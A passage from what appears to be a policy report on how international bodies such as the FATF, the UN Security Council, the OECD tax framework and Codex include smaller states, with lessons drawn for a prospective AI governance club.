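The guests have talked more about recognition than about texts. The Cayman Islands sent a delegation of six, led by the deputy premier, André Ebanks. In *The Cayman Islands participates in first FATF Regional Bodies’ Guest Initiative* (2024), by the Caribbean regional body CFATF, Ebanks said that having a place alongside G20 countries "speaks volumes of our current international standing". Jamaica's finance minister, Fayval Williams, linked that country's seat to maintaining confidence in its financial system. This is a real benefit for a small economy that depends on foreign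 banks, but Jamaica's neighbours don't automatically share it.

### Sitting in a body that can list you

Kenya took its FATF seat in February 2025, a year after the FATF put it on the grey list. The FATF's *Kenya* page links the country to the grey-list statements of June and October 2025, during its year as a guest, and of February 2026, just after that year ended. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) still listed Kenya in June 2026, and Kenya was not among the four countries that left the list in October. By November 2026 it had dealt with 13 of its 21 deficiencies, according to Njaaga's *Kenya seeks EU support to exit financial crime watchlists*.

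The FATF does not ask other countries to penalise a grey-listed one. Finland's financial supervisor explains in FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* that members need only consider the FATF's findings when they assess risks, and that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers. (The FATF also has a black list, currently of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, for which it does call for extra checks or countermeasures.)

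Other authorities use the FATF's grey list for their own purposes. AMLP Forum's *The European Commission amends Delegated Regulation 2016/1675* quotes the Commission as saying it took the FATF's February 2024 listing into account when it judged that Kenya and Namibia had strategic deficiencies. Kenya is now also on the EU's separate list of high-risk countries, and EU law requires banks to make additional checks on business with countries on that list. A guest country therefore sits with governments whose collective judgement can make its exporters' payments slower and more expensive.

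This could easily make a guest timid. A Kenyan delegate who disagrees with a large member about a new standard knows that the same member will later help decide whether Kenya has done enough to leave the list. There is no evidence that the FATF has punished a guest for speaking out, and its published action plans limit how far it could do so. But the delegate might still stay quiet, and nobody outside the meeting would know.

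There is also little evidence that a seat gets a country off the list sooner, as governments might hope. Senegal and Nigeria left the list at their first plenaries as guests, but they had already completed their action plans and received inspectors, so the seat cannot have been the cause. Namibia left before its term began (FATF, 2026). Kenya, the only guest that spent its whole term on the list, got no visible leniency. Even full membership doesn't protect a country, since South Africa, a member, left the list only in October 2025, on the same day as Nigeria (FATF, 2025).

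The timing suggests that a guest seat is partly a reward for compliance. When the FATF invited Nigeria, the head of its financial intelligence unit, Hafsat Bakari, called the invitation "a signal that we are on the right track". De Anda Madrazo wanted guests to act as "lighthouses in their region", which suggests that guests are also expected to promote the standards to their neighbours. An organisation is entitled to reward compliance, but if it does so with guest seats, the countries that find its rules hardest to apply will wait longest for a chance to explain their difficulties.

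Those countries often have the most to tell the FATF. allAfrica's *Nigeria and Kenya Have a Money Laundering Problem* (2026) notes that agencies in both countries failed to work together properly. An official who has spent two years trying to get the police, the tax office and the central bank to share files can explain which FATF requirements are unrealistic for a small administration, which a delegate from Luxembourg probably can't do. From this point of view, inviting Kenya while it was on the list was the scheme's best decision.

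An AI club would face the same problem if it began to rate countries' safeguards or decide which countries could use the most advanced models. Letting the region choose its representative would help here too. The club should also exclude the seat-holder from discussions of its own case, as it should any member. In June 2026 the FATF took a step towards regional choice by creating a Global Strategy Group made up of the chairs of the regional bodies. The regions choose these chairs, but the group can only advise the FATF president.

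### What a voting seat earns its holder

Unlike guests at the FATF, elected members of the UN Security Council have a vote to offer, and economists have measured what it brings them. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied aid to developing countries from the United States between 1946 and 2001 and from UN agencies between 1960 and 2001.

Kuziemko and Werker compared each country with itself, on and off the Council, because countries that win seats differ from those that do not, so comparing the two groups would mislead. After allowing for worldwide and regional trends in aid, they found that a seat raised the logarithm of a country's American aid by 0.466, an increase of about 59 percent (e^0.466 ≈ 1.59).

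They then divided the years into three groups according to how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. In busy years a vote should be worth more to a country that wants a resolution passed.

| Years on the Council | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Up 59%, about $16 million | Up 8%, about $1 million |
| Little news coverage | No clear change | No clear change |
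| Heavy news coverage | Up nearly 170%, about $45 million | Up 53%, about $8 million |

Three explanations could fit the averages: members might be selling their votes, a seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country's growing prominence might bring it both the seat and the aid. The split between busy and quiet years supports the vote-selling explanation. Governments start campaigning for a seat years ahead and can't know whether a war will break out during their term, so members served in busy years by chance.

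The timing also supports the vote-buying explanation. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the Council. It rose in the election year, stayed up during the term and fell back within two years after the country left. If donors had given more because they had just learned of the country's poverty, the increase would presumably have lasted longer.

Most of the increase in UN aid came through UNICEF, the children's agency, whose contributions to seat-holders rose by 63 percent in busy years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, so Kuziemko and Werker suspected that the United States was paying members through UNICEF as well as through its own aid. It could also punish them, as when it cut its aid to Yemen, then a member, after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War.

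The headline figures are less certain than the pattern. The 59 percent passes only a loose test of statistical significance, and the average increase in UN aid could easily be chance. The 170 percent depends heavily on how one treats countries that received no American aid in some years, because the logarithm of zero does not exist. Kuziemko and Werker counted such years as one dollar, which makes any move from no aid to some aid look enormous. When they left those years out, the increase in busy years was about 40 percent, which is still large and unlikely to be chance. They also could not know how members would have voted without the money, so the study shows that payments follow the value of a vote but not that they changed any votes.

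The World Bank's board provides a second test. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker 2010) compares developing countries that serve on the board with those that do not. Board members received more than twice as much funding from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which lends mainly to middle-income countries, an average of $60 million more. The gap was larger when many countries wanted loans, especially for countries in the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker found no significant effect on funding from the International Development Association, which serves the poorest countries.

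A director on that board usually represents a whole constituency of countries, but the extra lending went to the countries that were serving. A government represented by a neighbour could therefore see the neighbour's loans grow while its own stayed the same. Kaja and Werker attributed the extra lending more to informal rules and habits in the boardroom than to voting power. Directors who see each other constantly may be reluctant to refuse a colleague's project.

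### What a voting seat does for the region

Seat-holders might collect these benefits and still help their neighbours. Mikulaschek (2014), in *Minor Powers’ Influence in International Organizations*, tested this with the UN's response to African civil wars between 1990 and 2013. Different parts of Africa had a state on the Security Council in different years, for reasons that Mikulaschek treats as unrelated to the wars. This natural experiment compares how the Council responded to wars in a region when that region had a seat and when it did not.

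In years when a region had a seat, the UN sent an average of 938 more peacekeepers, along with larger budgets, to countries in that region that were at civil war. Mikulaschek checked the result with permutation tests, which reshuffle the data many times to see how often chance would produce such a gap. This is the best statistical evidence that a temporary seat can change what a powerful body does for a region.

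Mikulaschek's study does not establish how African members obtained larger missions. They may have argued well, or may have known which missions were short of troops. A permanent member might also have agreed to a larger mission in return for a vote on something else, which would make the peacekeepers themselves an inducement. Mikulaschek interprets the result as great powers deliberately sharing some influence with weaker states. Private and regional gains can also coincide, for example when the seat-holder is itself at war, as Rwanda was while on the Council in 1994.

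Judged by the voting rules alone, elected members of the UN Security Council should have almost no influence. One index of voting power counts how often each member would cast the decisive vote if members voted in every possible order. It gives each permanent member 19.6 percent of the power and each elected member less than 0.2 percent. Gifkins (2021), in *Beyond the Veto*, found that three permanent members, Britain, France and the United States, also led the drafting on 30 of the 39 subjects that had a lead drafter in 2019.

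A draft usually passes between those three first, then goes to Russia and China. The elected members get it last, with little time left and a strong hint not to change it. Some of them told researchers that their role was to be a rubber stamp. They have the right to vote, but they mostly lack the rights to see drafts in time and to propose text of their own.

They benefit because drafters want every member's support, even though nine of the fifteen votes are enough if no permanent member objects. Of the 1,328 resolutions the Council voted on between 2000 and 2020, 87 percent passed unanimously. Drafters think unanimity makes a resolution more likely to work, so a small country can ask for something in return for its vote. In 2007, Qatar and Indonesia had reservations about a peacekeeping resolution on Darfur, in Sudan, and the drafters changed the text until both could support it.

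Drafters particularly want the support of a member from the region concerned, and that member can directly influence the text. During the Council's negotiations over Libya in 2011, Lebanon acted as a link to the Arab League. The drafters added the words "no foreign occupation" at Lebanon's suggestion to the resolution that authorised the use of force.

*Elected member influence in the United Nations Security Council* (2019) drew on interviews and workshops with former diplomats, UN staff and others, and also concluded that elected members have more room to act than people usually suppose. In one of its cases, ten members, seven of them elected, asked in December 2014 for human rights in North Korea to go on the Council's agenda. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, so nine votes were enough, and the Council took the subject up that month despite China's opposition.

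Another case involved people on the UN's terrorism sanctions list, who had little chance to contest their listing. Denmark and Belgium pressed for fairer procedures during their terms on the Council, and in 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Pressure also came from Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, which campaigned from outside the Council, and from the EU's highest court, which had ruled against the way Europe applied the list.

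Former diplomats probably remember their successes better than their failures, so interviews may exaggerate how much elected members achieve. They also recorded failures, however. Kishore Mahbubani, who represented Singapore on the Council, recalled that a permanent member's ambassador had been surprised to see "tourists" trying to change the Council's arrangements.

### How much of this applies to a seat without a vote

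None of these studies covers a seat like the FATF's guest seats, and their results apply only partly to such seats. The aid that Kuziemko and Werker traced disappeared in years when votes mattered little. A holder with no vote should therefore attract little such aid, so a club worried about large members buying support has good reason to start with advisory seats.

That does not rule out every private benefit. If Kaja and Werker are right that habits in the boardroom matter more than votes, an adviser who attends every meeting might benefit from those habits too. But the World Bank's board approves loans, and a club that writes voluntary guidance has nothing similar to give. If the club also distributed computing time or access to models, a seat-holder might benefit from its term while the states it was supposed to speak for got nothing.

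The region would probably have less influence without a vote. Qatar and Indonesia could get changes because drafters wanted their votes, and the members that raised North Korea's human rights record won because they had nine votes. Lebanon's case is more encouraging because the drafters valued it largely for the Arab backing it could bring, and a state without a vote can bring that too. But that state has to be able to show that its neighbours agree with it, and the club has to care whether they do. Regional support matters a great deal to the Security Council because it makes binding decisions about war, but G7 drafters might consider a paper on AI testing usable without any support from Africa.

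A club could give its members a reason to negotiate with non-voting seat-holders by stating in every final text whether each holder supported it and why. But members could then also try to buy that support. Kuziemko and Werker recommended protecting the Security Council's rotating members from the financial influence of larger powers. An AI club that published holders' positions would need similar protection, such as a rule that holders disclose any new aid, chips or model access they receive from members during their term.

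## Bringing non-members in before the text is fixed

The right to speak or propose wording is worth much less once a club's members have agreed on a text among themselves. The best-studied attempt to let outsiders in before that point is the OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting, which negotiates rules for taxing multinational companies. It began in 2016 and now has 147 members, from the United States and China to Jamaica and Zambia. Officially they all take part on an "equal footing", and no AI club gives so many outsiders such a strong formal position.

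### What the countries were negotiating

Governments need rules on which countries may tax a multinational company's profits. Suppose a company mines copper in Zambia and sells it to its own trading office in Switzerland. If the mine charges the office a low price, most of the profit appears in Switzerland and Zambia can tax very little. Transfer pricing rules govern the prices companies use for such internal sales. The usual standard is the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed on, and working that out takes data and specialists that many tax authorities lack.

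The OECD wrote the main texts on international tax. They include a model treaty, which pairs of governments use as a starting point for dividing taxing rights, and a set of transfer pricing guidelines. Neither is binding, but governments copy them into treaties and tax laws. Companies and courts also often treat the OECD's interpretations as authoritative, even in countries that had no part in writing them.

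In 2013, after a series of tax avoidance scandals, the OECD and the G20 started a project to stop companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. G20 countries outside the OECD took part as associates, a status that gives non-members nearly all the rights of members within a single committee. Several developing countries joined the meetings as observers in January 2015, and the project completed its package of measures that year. The OECD offered associate status to every interested country only after the package was complete (*The 11th Meeting of the Inclusive Framework on BEPS*, Kluwer International Tax Blog, 2021).

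The OECD's *Background Brief Inclusive Framework for BEPS Implementation* requires countries that join to pay to take part, commit to the whole BEPS package, and apply it consistently. The package includes four minimum standards, which the OECD (2023) lists as measures against harmful tax regimes, measures against the abuse of tax treaties, reporting by companies on each country where they operate, and procedures for settling tax disputes. A country that joined in 2016 therefore had to accept a large set of existing rules before it had an equal say over future ones.

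Campaigners objected immediately. The headline of the Tax Justice Network's *OECD invites developing countries to join anti tax avoidance plan* (2016) added "but only after the rules have been written". Christian Aid welcomed equal participation in principle but called the plan no substitute for a global tax body. The South Centre (2026), a think tank set up by developing countries, believes that rich countries created the framework because the campaign for a UN tax body threatened the OECD's control. (Governments are now negotiating a UN tax convention as well, as Bajpai (2026) describes in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*.)

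Late entry into international tax negotiations dates back at least to the 1920s. In a 2021 article for Good Authority, the political scientist Martin Hearson described how the great powers settled important questions at the League of Nations in 1925. When lower-income countries tried to reopen them two years later, they found that the decisions were final. In *Imposing Standards*, Hearson adds that newcomers have to argue for changing the existing rules, which is harder than defending them.

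The promises a country makes on joining are also hard to undo. *Global Rules, Local Realities* (Hearson, Heitmüller and Dierich, 2026) found that the standards depend on one another, so a country that adopts one comes under pressure to adopt others.

### Who attends the meetings

The most detailed evidence on how the framework works comes from Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina, who interviewed 48 negotiators, policymakers and others in late 2019 and 2020 and obtained the OECD's attendance records for 2015 to 2019. They then looked for every case in which somebody had claimed that developing countries influenced the rules, found seven at the OECD, and compared these with one at the UN.

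Officials do most of the technical drafting in working parties, which typically bring together 10 to 30 experts two to four times a year. Every member of the framework may attend, but the records show that attendance is uneven.

| Members | Share of membership | Share of attendees at working parties |
|---|---|---|
| All those outside the OECD | Almost 75% | Less than 25% |
| Those outside both the OECD and the G20 | 67% | 11% |
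| Those in the OECD or the G20 | 33% | 89% |

On these figures, the average member in the OECD or the G20 sent about sixteen times as many people as the average member outside both. In a meeting of 30 experts, the 11 percent from outside both groups would be about three people, from a group of more than ninety jurisdictions.

The records count people, so the large teams that rich countries send explain part of the gap. But Christensen and colleagues found that the framework's expansion had little effect on the number of lower-income countries at technical meetings, and that most members said fairly little. The OECD supplied the records and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

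By contrast, about 450 delegates from 135 jurisdictions attended the framework's plenary in Cape Town in April 2025, according to the tax news site Regfollower. Much of the text already exists by the time the plenary meets, so a club that published only its plenary attendance could look far more inclusive than it is.

Many countries joined with no intention of influencing standards, so their absence is not necessarily a failure. Some wanted technical help or prestige, and others joined under pressure from the European Union. Those that did want influence faced a fast pace of work, late or missing translations and the cost of travelling to Paris.

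The framework also has a Steering Group, where members usually settle politically sensitive questions. When the researchers studied it, it had 24 seats, split equally between OECD members and others. Governments nominate candidates and members formally elect them, but the OECD's staff heavily influence the choice, looking for capable people and a balance of regions. Interviewees considered some members from outside the OECD very effective, but said that others attended erratically or hardly spoke.

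By September 2025 a British and a Jamaican official co-chaired the Steering Group, whose members included officials from Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia, according to the OECD (2025). Members sit in a personal capacity. The Zambian official may well know what Malawi wants, but does not sit on Malawi's behalf.

The small bureaus that run the working parties were less balanced. At the time of the study, Nigeria was the only country outside the OECD and the G20 with an official on any of them. Holding half the seats in the group that resolves disputes gives countries less influence if others decide which drafts reach it.

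### The sixth method and how to test a claim of influence

In 2014 and 2015 the OECD was already saying that developing countries had shaped its tax project. The African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), an association of African tax authorities, made a similar claim about its own work. Both pointed to the "sixth method", a simple way of pricing commodities that Zambia and several Latin American countries had written into their laws. (The OECD's guidelines already contained five other methods.)

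Under the sixth method, a tax office starts from a public market price. If copper trades at $9,000 a tonne, the office can base a mine's taxable income on that figure, even if the mine invoiced its Swiss sister company at $7,000. This leaves the company less room to manipulate the price, and the tax office doesn't need to search for comparable deals between unrelated companies.

In 2015 the OECD added some of the method's main ideas to its guidelines. That looks like a success for lower-income countries, but three questions help to establish whether they caused it:

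1. What was the prior aim? The best evidence is something the country wrote or did before the text was final, because people tend to remember wanting what they got.
2. What changed in the text? This means comparing the drafts from before and after the country acted, to see whether the wording moved towards its aim.
3. Who else wanted the change? If a more powerful government was pushing for the same thing, it might have happened anyway.

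Lower-income countries wanted a rule simple enough for a small tax office to apply to mining companies. The OECD published its draft in December 2014, a month before ATAF and three countries from its tax committee became observers. The draft already used quoted prices but was less simple than the national versions. It referred readers to separate work by the OECD and the World Bank for the practical difficulties of poorer countries. One delegate from an OECD country told the researchers that the final discussions left the proposal "very watered down", so the text moved away from the African aim of a simple rule after the African observers joined.

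More powerful countries had also wanted the change. Interviewees said Argentina and other Latin American countries led the effort, with support from large emerging economies. ATAF's staff recalled helping to build this alliance and submitting draft text. Other participants credited only the South African delegate, whose country belongs to the G20 and had taken part since 2013.

African officials saw the result as mostly symbolic, though it might help a tax office in a dispute with a company. ATAF put the OECD's version into its suggested legislation, but its members had not adopted it at the time of the research.

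Both organisations had reasons to believe the more flattering account. The OECD wanted to show that participation worked, and ATAF needed its members to see results. An AI club could make such claims much easier to check by publishing its dated drafts, with the comments on each, once the text is final.

### A clause won at the last moment

African officials had more success three years later with a rule about branches. Suppose a French bank has a branch in Dakar. The branch is legally part of the bank, so the two cannot really sell services to each other. The "Authorised OECD Approach", which the OECD added to its model treaty in 2010, treats them for tax purposes much as if they were separate companies. The branch can then deduct notional payments to its head office, which tends to shift taxable profit from Senegal to France.

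*The Relationship of Head Office and Its Foreign Permanent Establishments* (Baker, Blessing and colleagues, 2025) describes significant differences in how OECD countries taxed branches during the 20th century. By the 2010s, though, many OECD officials were strongly committed to the new approach. One negotiator from a lower-income country compared their efforts to promote it in Africa to missionary work.

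In 2016 the OECD began writing new guidance on an approach to taxing branch profits. African officials did not want the guidance to endorse the approach for everyone, because richer governments would then insist on it in treaty negotiations and companies could cite it in court. They raised this several times, but other delegates passed over it. When the working party was about to agree on the text, the African delegates jointly withheld their consent. The working party suspended the discussion and, after the two sides talked, added a clause. The final guidance, published in 2018, makes clear that the approach does not apply to countries that have left it out of their own tax laws and treaties.

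This case is much stronger on all three questions. The African delegates were defending methods that their countries already used, so their aim clearly predated the clause. The wording changed straight after they objected. A smaller developed country had wanted the same change and raised the issue at an earlier meeting, but it was flatly refused and gave up. Its delegate approached the African side afterwards, pleased that they had persisted. One government asking alone had failed, so the joint African action probably caused the change.

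The officials had prepared for this through ATAF's Cross-border Taxation Technical Committee. ATAF created the committee in 2014 to bring together the best tax specialists from its member authorities. In early 2022, eleven countries had officials on it, with Burkina Faso in the chair and Kenya as deputy, according to ATAF (2022). The committee works in three stages:

1. Before an important meeting of a working party or the Steering Group, its members go through the OECD's papers and agree on a common position.
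2. The few members who regularly attend the OECD's meetings present that position. At the time of the study, they could speak for ATAF's 38 member authorities.
3. Afterwards, the committee publishes technical notes that explain the results to African governments.

The committee gives African countries much of what a constituency provides without a formal shared seat. A delegate knows what absent neighbours think and can count on those present for support. The committee has also lasted, holding its 44th meeting in March 2026, where members discussed the latest changes to the minimum tax (ATAF, 2026). It has met between three and four times a year on average since it began.

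Personal contacts helped too. Some delegates privately told their African colleagues that they understood the argument but had instructions not to support it in the meeting. Delegates in that position may be relieved when someone else forces a compromise.

The African delegates succeeded at a very late stage partly because they asked for so little. Other countries could keep using the approach among themselves, so the clause had almost no effect on them and spared them some further delay. The delegates protected their countries from a rule they disliked, but they did not persuade the OECD to replace it, and Baker and colleagues were still examining the same approach in 2025. Winning a different approach at that stage would have been much harder, since the working party would have had to reopen two years of work.

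### A proposal that came early

The next negotiation was about taxing digital companies. Under the usual rules, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office or a factory. So a search engine or social network can earn a lot from customers in Kenya without paying tax on its profits there.

Chand's *Allocation of Taxing Rights in the Digitalized Economy* compares the three proposals for changing this that the Inclusive Framework had at the end of 2018. Britain wanted to give countries taxing rights based on the value a company gets from its users. The United States preferred to base them on the value of a company's brand and customer relationships in each country. The third proposal, called "significant economic presence", came from the G24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on international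 finance.

The G24 proposed that a country could tax a company with no office there if the company had enough local sales, users or digital content. A formula would then divide the company's profit between countries according to each country's share of its sales, assets, employees and users. Suppose the four factors count equally and a country has 10 percent of a company's sales, 14 percent of its users and none of its assets or employees. Its share of the profit is (10 + 14 + 0 + 0)/4, or 6 percent. If the company makes €1 billion in profit, the country can tax €60 million of it, compared with nothing under the old rule.

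In late 2019 the OECD's staff merged the three proposals into a "Unified Approach", which included none of the G24's main technical components. One of the people who wrote the G24 proposal called the result very far from a victory, but thought the proposal had changed the negotiations in two lasting ways.

One was "Amount B", a simplified way of applying transfer pricing rules. Developing countries had wanted simpler rules for years, and an OECD official who helped draft the new text said Amount B would not have been included without their influence. That is better evidence than a claim by the G24, though OECD staff also like to show that their process is inclusive. It is less clear that Amount B resulted from the G24's proposal in particular, since the staff could have been responding to the older requests.

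The OECD's staff changed how they worked, which also counts as influence. They began sending papers to the G24's negotiators in advance and calling them to find out what they would object to. An OECD official said that for one idea, the first three calls went to the United States, India and Nigeria. The staff called the American delegation because it could always be relied on for technical expertise, and the Indian and Nigerian delegates because those two people were so good. Nigeria could lose this advantage if its delegate changes jobs.

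Having a large country in the chair also helped. Another international official said the proposal would not have reached the G24's ministers without India as chair. Participants still regarded it as a joint proposal, which gave it more weight than an Indian paper would have had.

*At the Table, Off the Menu?*, a working paper from the same research, identifies four ways lower-income countries had some success. They joined the efforts of more powerful states, formed coalitions, sent negotiators respected as experts, or benefited when the OECD's staff anticipated their needs. The paper describes these achievements as modest and concludes that the huge growth in membership did not bring comparable growth in influence.

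The researchers chose these cases because somebody had claimed a success, so the cases are weak evidence of how often lower-income countries tried and failed. Interviewees may also exaggerate their own part. Still, the cases suggest that a region should prepare both an early proposal and a short list of clauses to defend at the end. An early proposal can change what everyone discusses, but it competes with proposals from the largest economies, and the people who merge the texts can drop its substance. A late objection can secure a sentence if the delegates are united and can block the text.

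### Gains in a deal that stalled

In October 2021 the negotiations produced an agreement with two parts. Pillar One would let countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits based on where their customers are. Pillar Two set a minimum tax of 15 percent.

ATAF said its committee had won three important results for Africa. The agreement covered all industries, not just digital ones, and it left out mining and oil, whose profits African producer countries wanted to keep taxing under the existing rules. It also lowered, from €5 million to €250,000, the sales a company needs in a small economy before that country can tax a share of its profits.

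Of these claims, the one about the lower sales threshold is the most convincing. A lower threshold mainly helps small economies, so it is hard to see why a large country would have pressed for it. The United States, by contrast, had an obvious interest in covering all industries, because a tax limited to digital companies would fall mostly on American ones. The OECD's tax director, Pascal Saint-Amans, told the committee that the deal "would have never been possible without ATAF's contribution", but he was a guest at its meeting and was unlikely to say otherwise.

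All three results concern Pillar One, and talks on it later stalled, as Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026) notes. African countries may have improved the text without collecting any tax from it, since influence over a draft achieves little if the most powerful participants then fail to adopt it.

Nigeria refused to join the agreement. Hearson praised its position as an example of technical experts and politicians working together, which he considers essential for lower-income countries. But 136 of the 140 members supported the deal, and it went ahead without the other four. Although the body works by consensus and the African delegates had been able to hold up a technical paper in 2018, these four governments could not, or did not, hold up an agreement that the G20's leaders wanted.

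### The G7 exempts American companies

The minimum tax did become law in many countries, including across the EU. It applies to multinationals with a yearly turnover of at least €750 million. Suppose a Japanese company earns €100 million in a country where it pays only 5 percent tax. The shortfall is 10 percentage points, or €10 million (ignoring some deductions), and three rules determine who can collect it:

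1. The country where the company earned the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country does not, Japan can collect it from the parent company under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If Japan does not either, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

Low-tax countries therefore gain little by staying below 15 percent, because another government can take the difference.

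In 2025 the United States demanded an exemption for its companies, arguing that it already had its own minimum tax. Republicans in Congress also proposed a "revenge tax", which would raise taxes on companies from countries whose taxes they considered unfair. The other G7 countries accepted the exemption in return for the removal of the revenge tax from the bill. On 28 June the G7 (2025) announced a shared understanding that American groups would be fully exempt from the second and third rules, for both domestic and foreign profits. It said it looked forward to developing the plan within the Inclusive Framework.

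Only seven governments had agreed to the plan, and the framework had more than 140 members with a right to object. In July, 28 countries criticised the plan in a confidential document seen by Bloomberg Tax (*OECD’s ‘Side-by-Side’ Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries*, 2025). China complained that giving one country special treatment violated fair competition. Germany, France, Italy and Britain, which had joined the June understanding, wanted the United States to provide more economic analysis.

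India asked the framework to consider other countries' concerns, and Brazil said that exempting only American companies was legally and politically unfeasible. Bloomberg Tax's *Countries Rework Minimum Tax to Appease US as Concerns Mount* (2025) reported that Washington had given everyone a deadline of 31 December. Abdul Chowdhary of the South Centre thought the plan's tone presumed that negotiators had already accepted an exemption. He also warned that each change would make the tax more expensive to run and raise less revenue, which matters most to developing countries. Bloomberg Tax's two reports named eleven of the critics, none of them African.

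Estonia, a small state, briefly stopped the plan in December. It formally opposed the exemption on the 10th, according to *Estonia Blocks OECD Adopting US' Global Min. Tax Exemption* (Pinner, 2025). A week earlier, its finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, had complained that Estonia had not expected an exemption for big economies when it agreed to the EU's minimum tax law. International Tax Review's *This week in tax* reported that China and several EU countries then dissented too.

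Estonia and Czechia dropped their opposition eight days after Estonia's objection. Bloomberg Tax's *Estonia, Czechia Drop Opposition to Revised Minimum Tax Deal* (2025) quotes the Czech finance ministry as saying that it had joined the consensus on the package "as proposed by the Inclusive Framework's co-chairs". This suggests that the December objections changed little in the draft. The African delegates in 2018 had asked for one sentence that others could accept, whereas Estonia was challenging the package's main purpose, and failure to agree could have brought back the American revenge tax.

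The framework adopted the package on 5 January 2026. Comparing the G7's statement with the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* gives a rough measure of what six months of wider negotiation changed. (A safe harbour is a rule that spares a company the full calculation if it meets a simpler condition.)

| Subject | G7 understanding, June 2025 | Inclusive Framework package, January 2026 |
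|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Groups with an American parent | Groups with a parent in any eligible country that meets minimum tax requirements |
| Fair competition | A commitment to deal with any substantial risks | A review based on evidence |
| Administration | Simpler rules | Simpler rules |
| Tax incentives | Better treatment of certain tax credits | A safe harbour for incentives tied to real activity |
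| Domestic top-up taxes | Their success was a consideration | They remain a primary mechanism |

The final package kept almost all of the G7's outline. Ireland's government said in its *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) that the package "delivers on" the G7 statement. The clearest difference is that the exemption no longer names a single country. China, India and Brazil had asked for more equal treatment, so they may have influenced this wording. But the G7 had already recognised in June that the issue was relevant to other countries, and a general rule was an easy way to make the exemption acceptable. The accountancy firm EY (2026) still summarised the practical effect as an exemption for American multinationals.

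Developing countries kept the part that matters most to them, the domestic top-up tax. If an American company pays 5 percent on €100 million of profit in Ghana, Ghana can still use such a tax to collect the €10 million needed to reach 15 percent. If Ghana doesn't have one, no other country can now collect that money under the other two rules, although the United States applies its own minimum tax. Some governments could therefore be tempted to keep their rates low again to compete for American investment.

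In March 2026, ATAF's head, Mary Baine, questioned whether the 15 percent floor would last and whether such complicated rules were practical for African countries (Baine 2026, *Opening Remarks*). ATAF had sent the OECD written comments on simplification and on exemptions for small amounts, while helping African governments prepare for the UN negotiations. ATAF's specialists were still working on details in a package whose main terms the G7 had chosen.

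The G7 has also returned to digital taxation. In May 2026 its finance ministers said they expected a progress report by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that the framework's members have since asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work. ATAF and the G24 have a better opportunity here than they had with the minimum tax, because they can submit proposals before the G7's members have traded concessions with each other. An AI club that wants useful advice from outsiders should ask for it at the same stage.

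## Paying for and preparing the people who attend

An early invitation does little for a government that can't afford to send anyone or whose official arrives unprepared. The fullest record of an attempt to fix this comes from food safety. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards, such as limits on pesticide residues, under two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Any member of either agency can take part, as *What You Don’t Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* explains, so Codex is not a club. Its experience is evidence of what money and training do for governments that already have the right to attend, but not of whether a club would listen to non-members.

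### What a delegation needs

In *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*, a 2010 report to FAO, Slorach, Kedera and colleagues drew on visits to ten countries in Africa and Latin America to describe what kept poorer countries from taking an active part. The obstacles they list go well beyond air fares.

Suppose Benin wants to comment on a draft Codex limit for pesticide residues in pineapples. The French translation may arrive late. The official who receives it has to consult several ministries, because most governments split responsibility for food safety, and then find a laboratory that can measure residues in Beninese fruit. The official also has to ask exporters what limit they could accept and neighbouring countries whether they will support Benin in the meeting. The delegate then needs travel clearance and a visa. If last year's delegate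 has changed jobs, the new one must also learn how Codex meetings work.

Brazil has a technical working group for every Codex committee. According to FAO's *Report on Codex Alimentarius and Food Safety in the Region* (2010), Brazil attended 35 of the 38 Codex meetings held between July 2007 and July 2009, more than any other country in Latin America or the Caribbean.

EU governments meet in Brussels before each Codex session and then present a single position. Slorach and colleagues thought this too expensive for regions with many poor countries. Latin American governments do much of their coordination electronically. In the meeting, one of them states the common position and several others speak in support, which the consultants found very effective. A website alone achieves less. Africa's Codex site had a chat function and a database of experts, but governments hardly used the site and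 did not keep the database up to date. The African tax officials' preparatory committee had an advantage over the website because its members had to agree on a position before a particular meeting.

### How the Codex Trust Fund chose whom to pay

FAO and WHO launched the Codex Trust Fund in 2003 because the cost of attending meetings was keeping many countries away. They hoped to raise $40 million over 12 years, according to UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum*. The fund mainly paid for travel and daily expenses, and sorted countries into groups by income. The table shows the groups for 2010 and each group's share of funded participants in 2009.

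| Income group | Eligible countries | In Africa | In Latin America and the Caribbean | Target share of support | Years of support | Share of participants, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, including all least developed countries | 59 | 37 | 1 | 60% | 7 | 80% |
| Lower middle | 30 | 5 | 3 | 30% | 5 | 16% |
| Upper middle | 27 | 4 | 10 | 10% | 3–4 | 4% |

Every country in a group got support for the same number of meetings and ranked the ones it wanted to attend. Each had to pay a growing share of its own costs until support ended.

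Applicants had to name their delegates and describe how they would prepare and report back. A country could lose its next grant if its delegate did not file a report. These conditions encouraged governments to prepare, but also favoured those that already had a competent Codex office. Slorach and colleagues found that this office was chronically short of resources in many of the countries that most needed the money.

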